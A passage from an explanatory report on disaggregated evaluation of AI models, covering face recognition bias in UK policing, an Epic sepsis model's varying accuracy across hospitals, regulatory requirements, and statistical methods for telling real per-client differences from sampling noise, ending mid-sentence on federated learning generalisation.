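At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. Among Black people, nearly all the false matches were for women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The measured rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for White people, but the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, so the true ratio could easily be much smaller or larger. The evidence that a gap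 exists is still strong (p < 0.001).

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches for every group, but the software then finds fewer of the people it should find. The drop is largest for Black people, of whom it finds 86.9%, compared with 91.3% of White people and 97.9% of Asian people. The operator's choice of threshold therefore affects both how unequal the system is and whether the inequality lies in false matches or missed ones. An evaluation that reported only the ranking, without a threshold, would have shown no notable inequality.

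The people most exposed to a false match are those whose custody photographs are in the database, because they may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for, so the laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the mix of people searched for had matched national arrest figures. Black women would then make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they account for only about 1% of arrests in the six groups. White men would still be the largest group among the false matches, at 29%, but they account for about 69% of the arrests.

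The error rates in the table are not estimates of how often police accuse the wrong person, because the test differs from police work in several ways. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well posed, whereas pictures from security cameras often are not. The real database doesn't contain equal numbers from each group. Officers also check the list of candidates before acting on it, a step the laboratory did not test.

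The test also did not establish why the software treats groups differently, though the software's age may have played a part. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were running version 5.5 of a product that had reached version 5.9. The article also reports the manufacturer's claim that the upgrades significantly reduced bias, though the manufacturer has an obvious interest in saying so.

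In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, said she was disappointed that nobody had told her office about the findings earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold would have that effect, since it removes both guilty and innocent people from the list of candidates.

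According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. It planned to test the replacement early in 2026. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that it also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology. A lack of statistically significant bias doesn't rule out bias, because a real difference can fail a significance test if the test has too few people in it. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software returned false matches for 1.2% of searches for Black women and for none of the White volunteers, and the laboratory considered even that variation too small to assess.

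### Harm from face recognition in use

The laboratory's figures come from a test, and nobody has linked them to a particular wrongful accusation. According to Quinn's report *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said they knew of no harm in any individual case, and attributed this to luck more than design. Their association, the APCC, called the bias "concerning" and criticised how the technology had gone into operational use.

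Harm from deployed systems is better documented in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher false-positive rates during actual use in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

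The same article mentions a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match. Her case shows that errors can do serious damage, but not which groups suffer them more often. Finding that out requires a count of all searches, including those without errors, which police forces and shops seldom publish.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is its *AUROC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get an AUROC of 0.5, and a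 perfect model would get 1.

Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Outside researchers found much lower values. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and arrived at 0.65. The largest, by Lyons and colleagues (2023), covered nine hospitals.

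| Hospital | Patients | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The mean of the nine values is 0.65, or 0.63 when weighted by number of patients, but at hospital A, the largest, the model was barely better than chance. The values were lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis and highest at the two with the least, though hospital H doesn't fit the pattern. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish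 from other conditions in very sick patients.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and those of outside researchers reflects different definitions of sepsis rather than differences between hospitals. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at their own hospital and, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, which relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested another model in a single health system and found that its measured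 performance varied substantially with the definition. Hospitals are therefore best compared within a study that applies the same definition to all of them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022. They followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after the new model went live. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers chose the alarm threshold for each at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

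| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one, which had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at all four sites. The gap between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, but it was still wide enough to matter in practice, particularly for the thresholds. If a hospital like Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both use the same product.

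The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but only a fifth of the patients flagged there developed sepsis, because sepsis is rare among its patients. In Oregon, where the AUROC is lower and sepsis is more common, a quarter did.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that does not appear in the other figures. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases there means catching about 42% of all cases, while the corresponding figure at Emory is about 54%. The difference depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, which is unrelated to the quality of the model's predictions.

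Wong and colleagues suggest two further causes. First, the model seems better at recognising sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that begins during a stay. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Second, Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with sicker patients. These explanations overlap, and four health systems are too few to separate them.

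When the researchers compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, the model's performance varied with each group's sepsis rate. They saw no sign that it performed disproportionately badly for any group.

Unlike the tumour and satellite results, these figures come from a model that was already sending alarms to doctors and nurses, which makes them more relevant but harder to interpret. The researchers' definition of sepsis included orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts a doctor to order them can make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

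### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls for results by group in two places for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most face searches by police and many medical devices. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the developer's technical file to give accuracy for such groups as well as overall, without the qualifier "when appropriate". Authorities can demand the technical file, but a hospital that buys the system normally sees only the instructions. The Act lets developers decide which groups to report and sets no limit on the size of a gap between groups.

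As adopted, the Act applied these duties to uses such as policing from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act doesn't bind British police.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, along with the overall result. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, even when final.

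The sepsis model's results varied with the hospital and its mix of patients, so breaking them down by demographic subgroup would not have revealed the variation. Article 10 of the EU Act comes closer to addressing this problem. It requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to reflect the geographical and practical setting where people will use it. But this requirement covers the data, so a developer could meet it with a test set from thirty hospitals and still publish a single pooled score.

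## How can real differences between clients be told from sampling noise?

When a developer publishes a score for each hospital or user, some of the differences between the scores are real, and some come from luck in which cases ended up in each client's test.

### Equally served clients with unequal scores

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for each of 100 clients, and an evaluator tests it on 20 items per client. The clients' scores will still differ.

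| Correct answers out of 20 | Score | Expected share of clients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 12.2% |
| 19 | 95% | 27.0% |
| 18 | 90% | 28.5% |
| 17 | 85% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 80% | 9.0% |
| 15 or fewer | 75% or less | 4.3% |

The client at the 10th percentile scores 80%. The worst of the 100 clients scores 70% or less about two times in three, and the gap between the best and worst averages about 30 points. A reader would mistake this sampling noise for a tail of badly served clients.

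If a client's true accuracy is $a$, its score on $n$ independent items has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a true accuracy of 90%, that is 6.7 percentage points with 20 items and 3 with 100. Halving the noise requires four times as many items.

### Subtracting the noise from the spread

Let $S^2$ be the observed variance of the clients' scores, $\tau^2$ the variance of their true accuracies, and $\sigma_c^2 = a_c(1-a_c)/n_c$ the sampling variance of client *c*'s score. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that on average

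$$\mathbb{E}\left[S^2\right] = \tau^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sigma_c^2$$

The observed variance is therefore too large by the average sampling variance, which an evaluator can estimate and subtract. For a client with score $\hat a_c$, an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance $\sigma_c^2$ is $\hat a_c(1-\hat a_c)/(n_c-1)$.

Suppose the clients' true accuracies have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and each client again has 20 items. The scores will have a variance of about 0.0069, or a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The average sampling variance is 0.0044, nearly two-thirds of the total. Subtracting it leaves 0.0025, which is the square of the true standard deviation of 5 points.

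With few clients, the subtraction can produce a negative number. The workshop slides *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) trace the formula to the statistician William Cochran in 1954 and replace negative results with zero, as is conventional. This brings back a slight upward bias because it corrects only underestimates.

Fairness software often reports the gap between the best and worst groups. Sampling noise also tends to inflate this gap, and there is no equally simple correction for it. The bias grows as groups shrink, so a model can look more unequal by language than by age merely because some languages have few speakers in the test set.

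The bootstrap, a common way of measuring uncertainty, adds to this noise. It draws new test sets at random from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The new scores scatter around the observed scores, which already scatter around the true accuracies, so the noise enters twice. In the example, the bootstrapped scores would have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, and subtracting the noise once would only reduce it to 8.3, the standard deviation of the observed scores. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice. On the Adult income dataset, where some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 people, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

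### Intervals and tests for single clients

The variance describes the clients as a whole. For a single client, the usual tool is a 95% confidence interval. The simplest version, the *Wald interval*, extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the score. If the model answers 14 of a client's 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 50% to 90%, so the test barely narrows down how well the model serves that client.

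For a client with 20 out of 20, the Wald interval has zero width, even though the model could still err on other items from that client. With 20 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the interval contains the true accuracy only 88% of the time, mostly because of these perfect scores. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100% for a perfect score. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which measures how far two clinical models disagree, also found in simulations that Wald intervals missed the true value too often. It warns against taking the p-value of a very small subgroup at face value.

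*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* solves part of this problem. It pools data from all groups to estimate the variance of a single observation, then divides that variance by each group's size. In tests on hospital data, intervals built this way contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance did not.

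All these intervals assume that the items are independent. The same paper reanalysed a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems that used 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. A system that misunderstands one snippet from a speaker is likely to misunderstand others from the same person. When the researchers averaged each speaker's snippets first, the intervals became much wider. Evidence that race and gender interacted had looked strong when each snippet was counted separately (p < 0.001), but it disappeared after the averaging.

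An evaluator who checks many clients also needs to allow for the number of checks. If a model's true accuracy for a client is 90%, it has a 1.1% chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 items right. This result is fairly strong evidence of a problem if the client was chosen in advance, but among 100 clients with 90% true accuracy, about one will score that low by chance.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 100 clients, a 5% risk becomes 0.05% per client, and only clients with 12 or fewer correct answers are flagged. This limits false alarms but misses most real failures. A client whose true accuracy is 70% would be flagged only 23% of the time, compared with about 97% if each client had 100 items.

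The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clients, instead of the chance of any false alarm. Suppose ten of the 100 clients have a true accuracy of 70% and the rest 90%. With 20 items each and a limit of 10%, the procedure would typically flag clients with 13 or fewer correct answers, which would find about four of the ten, compared with two under Bonferroni. Neither correction adds information, so a client with low accuracy may go unflagged because it had too few test items.

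### Pulling scores towards the mean

*Shrinkage* uses the other clients' results to improve the estimate for each one. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that clients' true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that each client's number of correct answers is a binomial draw. The evaluator estimates the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true accuracies from all clients, then estimates client *c*'s accuracy as

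$$\tilde a_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c+m}\,\hat a_c + \frac{m}{n_c+m}\,\mu, \qquad m = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2}-1$$

With a mean of 0.9 and a true spread of 0.05, *m* is 35. The estimate is the score the client would have if 35 imaginary items, answered correctly at the average rate, were added to its real ones. For the client with 14 out of 20, it is (14 + 31.5) / (20 + 35), or about 83%, with a 95% range of roughly 72% to 91%. A client with 140 out of 200 has the same raw score of 70%, but its estimate is 73% because it has ten times as many real items.

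The weight on the client's own score is 20/55, or 36%, which is also the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences (0.0025 out of 0.0069). The smaller the real differences between clients, the closer their estimates move to the mean.

Shrinkage is well established outside model evaluation. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that regulatory guidance on clinical trials proposes it for estimating a treatment's effect in different subgroups, and that it substantially reduces errors across subgroups in simulations.

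But a method that lowers average error can still hide the clients that a model fails. Suppose 90 of the 100 clients have a true accuracy of 91.7%, and the other ten are small clients with a true accuracy of 75%. The mean and standard deviation are still 90% and 5 points, so the formula is the same. If the small clients have 20 items each, each gets about 15 right, and shrinkage raises their average estimate to 84.5%. Adding up their results reveals the failure, because together they got about 150 out of 200 right, a joint accuracy of 75%, give or take 6 points.

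The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that a client's size is unrelated to its accuracy. Hospital death rates, for example, sometimes vary with size or case volume. *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that death rates after heart attacks in England were 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400, against a mean of 5.3%. Size made no significant difference for strokes or hip fractures. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies and found that the odds of dying were about 10% lower in hospitals that treat many sepsis patients. These figures measure quality of care, but a model's accuracy could depend on size for similar reasons, such as older equipment.

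An evaluator can reduce the danger by shrinking each client's estimate towards the mean for clients of its size. In the example, the estimates for the ten small clients would then move towards 75%. This doesn't help a single client that is unlike all the others. If one client has a true accuracy of 60% and 20 test items, its estimate will be about 79%, and only more items can bring it much closer to 60%.

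Shrunken estimates also misrepresent the tail. In the example with a true spread of 5 points, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, while the shrunken estimates have one of only 3. The 10th percentile is therefore too low when calculated from the raw scores and too high when calculated from the shrunken estimates.

### Structured regression for crossed groups

When groups combine several attributes, an evaluator can borrow information from the most similar groups. *A structured regression approach* demonstrates this with a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital, using records from 130 US hospitals. The test sets held 5,000 admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. A quarter of the groups had fewer than ten observations, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had six.

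The method describes each group *g* by a list of features $\phi_g$. Some are shared, such as being female or over 80, and one is unique to the group. Others describe the patients' health, such as how often they had been in hospital the year before. The method then chooses coefficients θ that minimise

$$\sum_{g}\frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_g-\hat a_g\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

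The first part rewards staying close to the observed scores, especially those of large groups. The second penalises every nonzero coefficient. With λ = 0, the features unique to each group reproduce the raw scores exactly. A very large λ gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose the intermediate value that best predicted held-out data.

The researchers drew these test sets from a pool of almost 74,000 admissions that they had not used to train the model, so they could compare the estimates with the results for the whole pool. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage were much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

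The penalty makes it hard to detect a failure confined to one combination of attributes. In the earlier example of four equally large patient groups, age and sex separately predict 80% for everyone, so only the features unique to each group can capture the gap between 95% and 65%. The method has the least data for estimating the coefficients of those features, and with six patients in a group the penalty will usually set them to zero.

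The paper also tests whether adding features improves the fit, which can show whether groups differ at all. It found no detectable difference between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed. The researchers attribute this to the small samples and caution against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

### Model-labelled and synthetic test data

Recent methods make up for missing test items with predictions. In *prediction-powered inference*, a cheap predictor, often a language model acting as judge, grades every item, and people grade a random sample. If a client has $N_c$ items, of which people graded $n_c$, the estimate is

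$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{\text{all items}} f_i+\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{\text{graded items}}(y_i-f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the predicted grade and $y_i$ the human one. Suppose a judge passes 84% of a client's 1,000 answers. Among 20 answers that people also graded, the judge passed 17 and the people 16. The judge was 5 points too generous, so the estimate is 79%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it depends on only 20 items and can be noisy if the judge often disagrees with people.

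Kawano, Li and Parker combined this idea with shrinkage in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of task using a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. They knew the results for all 9,324 questions, so they could measure the errors in their estimates directly. They used a weak predictor, whether a small language model had answered the question correctly, and a strong one, the share of earlier models that had.

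| Typical error, in percentage points | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with less weight on poor predictors | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Raw scores shrunk towards a predicted mean | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Predictions and shrinkage by task category | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With the weak predictor, the plain method did worse than using no predictions. Shrinking every task type's estimate towards one common mean barely helped, unlike with diabetes patients, probably because tasks differ far more in difficulty than patient groups do, so the overall mean is a poor guide to any one task type. Most of the gain came from shrinking each task type's estimate towards a value predicted for that type.

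The researchers also studied 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 categories. Ratings predicted by a language model agreed only loosely with individual users' ratings (a correlation of 0.40) but closely with the category averages (0.93). In the quarter of categories with the least data, combining these predictions with other facts about the conversations narrowed the intervals from an average of 15 points to 7.

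Those sparse categories also had the lowest satisfaction. More precision is most useful there, but a wrong assumption would also cause the largest errors there, because shrinkage moves those estimates the most. Kawano and colleagues report that the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. For the chatbot data, though, they weighted each category by its traffic, so this result is weak evidence about the small categories.

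These methods work only if the graded responses are a random sample. When the researchers made rejected responses about twice as likely to be graded as others, the estimates were too low, and grading more responses did not correct them. Companies that mostly review conversations after a complaint would have this problem.

A more radical approach is to generate extra test cases for each small group, using a generative model trained on the test set, as van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) do in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error of the estimated accuracies fell from 20.3 with real test data alone to 11.9. However, the generator has no new information about a small group. It fills the gaps with patterns learned from everyone else, which amounts to a form of shrinkage, and van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail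 when a group has only a handful of real cases.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* reports that language models standing in for survey respondents give too few extreme answers. A test population of simulated users would therefore probably include too few of the unusual users whom a model is most likely to serve badly.

### The distribution without the names

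Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how many clients a model fails, which is easier than finding out which ones. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate the problem with coins that are each flipped twice. Similarly, suppose each client has two test items, and the model gets both right for a quarter of clients, both wrong for a quarter, and one right for half. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce this spread of scores, from 0% to 100%, if every client's true accuracy were 50%. Real differences would produce more clients with two right or two wrong.

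The general method relies on *moments*, the averages of $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on across clients. The chance of getting two items right is $a^2$, so the share of clients with two out of two estimates the average of $a^2$. If each of *K* clients has *t* items and client *c* gets $X_c$ right, an unbiased estimate of the *k*th moment is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\binom{X_c}{k}\Big/\binom{t}{k}$$

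for any *k* up to *t*. A computer then searches for a distribution of accuracies whose moments come as close as possible to these estimates.

Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated distribution as the average distance the clients' accuracies would have to move to turn it into the true one. With $t$ items per client, the error from raw scores falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, however many clients there are. The error from their method falls in proportion to $1/t$ given enough clients, and they prove that no method can guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$. For 20 items that limit is 1.25 points, whereas the raw scores in the example with identical clients are off by 5.1 points on average.

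"Enough clients" can mean a great many. One term in their guarantee grows like $3^t/\sqrt K$, and $3^{20}$ is about 3.5 billion. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, avoid the difficulty by choosing the distribution *Q* under which the observed results are most probable:

$$\hat Q=\arg\max_Q\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log\int_0^1\binom{t}{X_c}a^{X_c}(1-a)^{t-X_c}\,dQ(a)$$

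This matches the $1/t$ rate when *t* is small compared with the logarithm of the number of clients. It still works for somewhat larger *t*, where matching moments fails because the high moments are too noisy. The problem goes back to the 1960s, when the psychologist Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each answered a few test questions.

Adding more clients cannot make up for having too few test items per client. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 85% for half its clients and 95% for the rest, while another has 75% for a tenth of its clients and 91.7% for the rest. Both have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points. With two items per client, both models produce the same results on average: 81.25% of clients get both right, 17.5% get one right and 1.25% get none. No number of clients would therefore show which model has the lower accuracy of 75%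 for a tenth of them. With three items per client, the results differ so slightly that it would take tens of thousands of clients to tell the models apart.

Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, worked out this limit for distributions that form a smooth curve. When the number of items per client, *t*, is below about the logarithm of the number of clients, *n*, different smooth curves can produce exactly the same data. When *t* is above about $n^{2/(2s+1)}$, where *s* measures the curve's smoothness, the error shrinks as fast as if the evaluator knew every client's true accuracy. They extend the result to clients with unequal numbers of items, but assume that a client's accuracy is unrelated to how many items it has. A failure concentrated among clients with few items would violate this assumption, which is also needed for simple shrinkage.

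### Amazon reviewers at the 10th percentile

Amazon-WILDS, from the same collection as the satellite benchmark, tests how well a model predicts from a product review how many stars, one to five, the reviewer gave. Each reviewer is a client, and the benchmark ranks models by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues tested a small language model on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers whose reviews were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the 10th percentile, and ranged from 12% to 100% across individual reviewers.

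If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, a score based on 75 reviews would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, the model would get 49 of 75 reviews right, or 65.3%. Koh and colleagues' random baseline is almost the same, at 65.4%. The actual 10th-percentile accuracy is more than 11 points lower, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap.

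Attributing 6.5 of the 18 points between the average and the 10th percentile to noise would overstate its effect, because noise adds to the variance, not directly to the gap. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an 18-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 13 points, which puts the 10th percentile of the true accuracies at about 55%, only about one point above the published figure. Some of the remaining spread may come from the reviews themselves, since Koh and colleagues note that some people might write text that doesn't reveal their rating.

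The evidence for a gap is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of models. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives. Group DRO focuses training on the groups with the highest loss, CORAL and IRM are designed to learn patterns that hold across reviewers, and reweighting gives every star rating equal influence.

| Training method | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
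|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Reweighting | 68.6% | 52.0% |

With 75 reviews, a reviewer's score can only change in steps of 1.3 points, and the best and worst methods are less than one and a half steps apart at the 10th percentile. Repeating the training moved some methods' 10th-percentile scores by 0.8 points. A new sample of reviewers would typically move them by about another 0.7 points, although the scores of methods tested on the same reviewers would tend to rise and fall together. Group DRO ranks fourth by average accuracy and second at the 10th percentile, but its lead over CORAL there is 0.4 points, too little to show that it is more accurate for the worst-served reviewers.

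## What do the clients tested say about clients never tested?

The Amazon benchmark tests a model on reviewers whose reviews were not in its training data. Many other tests only hold back some examples from clients that also supplied training data. Their scores apply to the hospitals or phone users who took part, but developers usually also want to know how well the model will work at the next hospital that buys the software, or on the millions of phones that contributed no data.

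### Splitting the clients as well as the data

Yuan and colleagues measure both by dividing a dataset twice. They set aside about 20% of the clients, then hold back some examples from each remaining client and train on the rest. This *three-way split* gives one score on the training examples, one on the held-back examples from participating clients, and one on the clients that took no part.

The *out-of-sample gap* is the drop from training examples to new examples from the same clients. The *participation gap* is the further drop from there to clients that took no part. If *K* clients took part and all clients count equally, the participation gap in terms of client risk is

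$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal P}\left[R_c(h)\right]-\frac1K\sum_{c\ \text{took part}}R_c(h)$$

Both terms refer to data the model has not seen, so they differ only in whose data it is. A test that splits only the clients, or only each client's examples, can't isolate this gap.

| Accuracy | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits only | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
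| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 categories) | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 categories) | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Stack Overflow (next word) | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% |

Models did worse on new clients in all six tasks, though this drop was usually much smaller than the out-of-sample gap, the drop from training examples to new examples from the same clients. On CIFAR-100, the out-of-sample gap was 42.6 points, and accuracy fell by another 3 points for new clients. The 3-point drop is uncertain because Yuan and colleagues held out only 20 clients. The clients' scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so their average has a standard error of about one point. The drop for new clients was larger, at 4.3 points, when all the training data were on one server, so federated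 training isn't the cause.

On the handwritten digits, the model's error rate was nearly three times as high for new writers (1.1%) as for participating ones (0.4%). At the 5th percentile, accuracy was 91.7% for new writers and 100% for participating ones, but this gap could arise even if the model were equally accurate for everyone within each group. An accuracy of 91.7% is eleven out of twelve, which suggests that the writer at that percentile had about a dozen test digits and one error. If every writer had twelve digits, 12.4% of new writers would have at least one error, compared with 4.7% of participating writers, which is just too few to affect the 5th percentile. On the other five tasks, the gap at the 5th percentile was between 0.1 and 2 points.

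### Why some artificial clients show no gap

Researchers who have no data from real clients often divide a public dataset among artificial ones. A common method gives each client its own mix of labels, such as mostly threes and sevens, and picks the images for each label at random from the whole dataset. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the EMNIST digits, the clients' label mixes differed more than those of real writers, but they found no significant participation gap.

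A short calculation shows why. Suppose clients differ only in their labels, so the model's error rate on label *k* is the same number $r_k$ for everyone. If label *k* makes up a share $\pi_{ck}$ of client *c*'s data, the client risk is $\sum_k \pi_{ck} r_k$, and the participation gap is

$$\sum_k\left(\bar\pi_k^{\,\text{new}}-\bar\pi_k^{\,\text{part}}\right)r_k$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average share of label *k* among new or participating clients. With many clients in each group the two average mixes are nearly equal, so the gap almost vanishes, however much individual clients differ. A real new writer may form sixes in a way that no participating writer did, which changes the error rate on sixes itself.

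Yuan and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. A label-only client's sixes come from many writers, so a few such clients already cover most ways of writing a six. As evidence, they estimated the entropy of each client's images, which measures how varied the images are. It averaged 48 nats for label-only clients and 44 for real writers.

To make more realistic clients, the researchers used a pretrained neural network to group similar images within each label, then matched groups across labels so that each client received images in a consistent style. The participation gap reappeared with these clients. The CIFAR clients in the table were made this way, so their gaps depend partly on how the researchers defined similarity.

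Scott (2026), in *Data Heterogeneity and Personalization in Federated Learning*, fitted a statistical model to the mix of labels in real clients' data and used it to generate artificial clients. Training on these clients resembled training on the real ones more closely than training on randomly assembled clients did. But the artificial clients still lacked some of the differences between real clients that affected training, so a simulation that copies only the label mix will probably understate how much a model's performance drops on new clients.

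### What narrows the participation gap

As Yuan and colleagues increased the number of participating clients, accuracy on new clients rose steadily and the participation gap tended to shrink. Adding clients also adds data, so they ran a second experiment on the EMNIST digits with the total amount of training data fixed. The setups ranged from 5% of the clients contributing 128 examples each to 80% contributing 8 each. Spreading the same amount of data over more clients raised accuracy for both new and participating clients.

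*Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. If *K* clients contribute *n* examples each and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the loss on new clients and the training loss is at most

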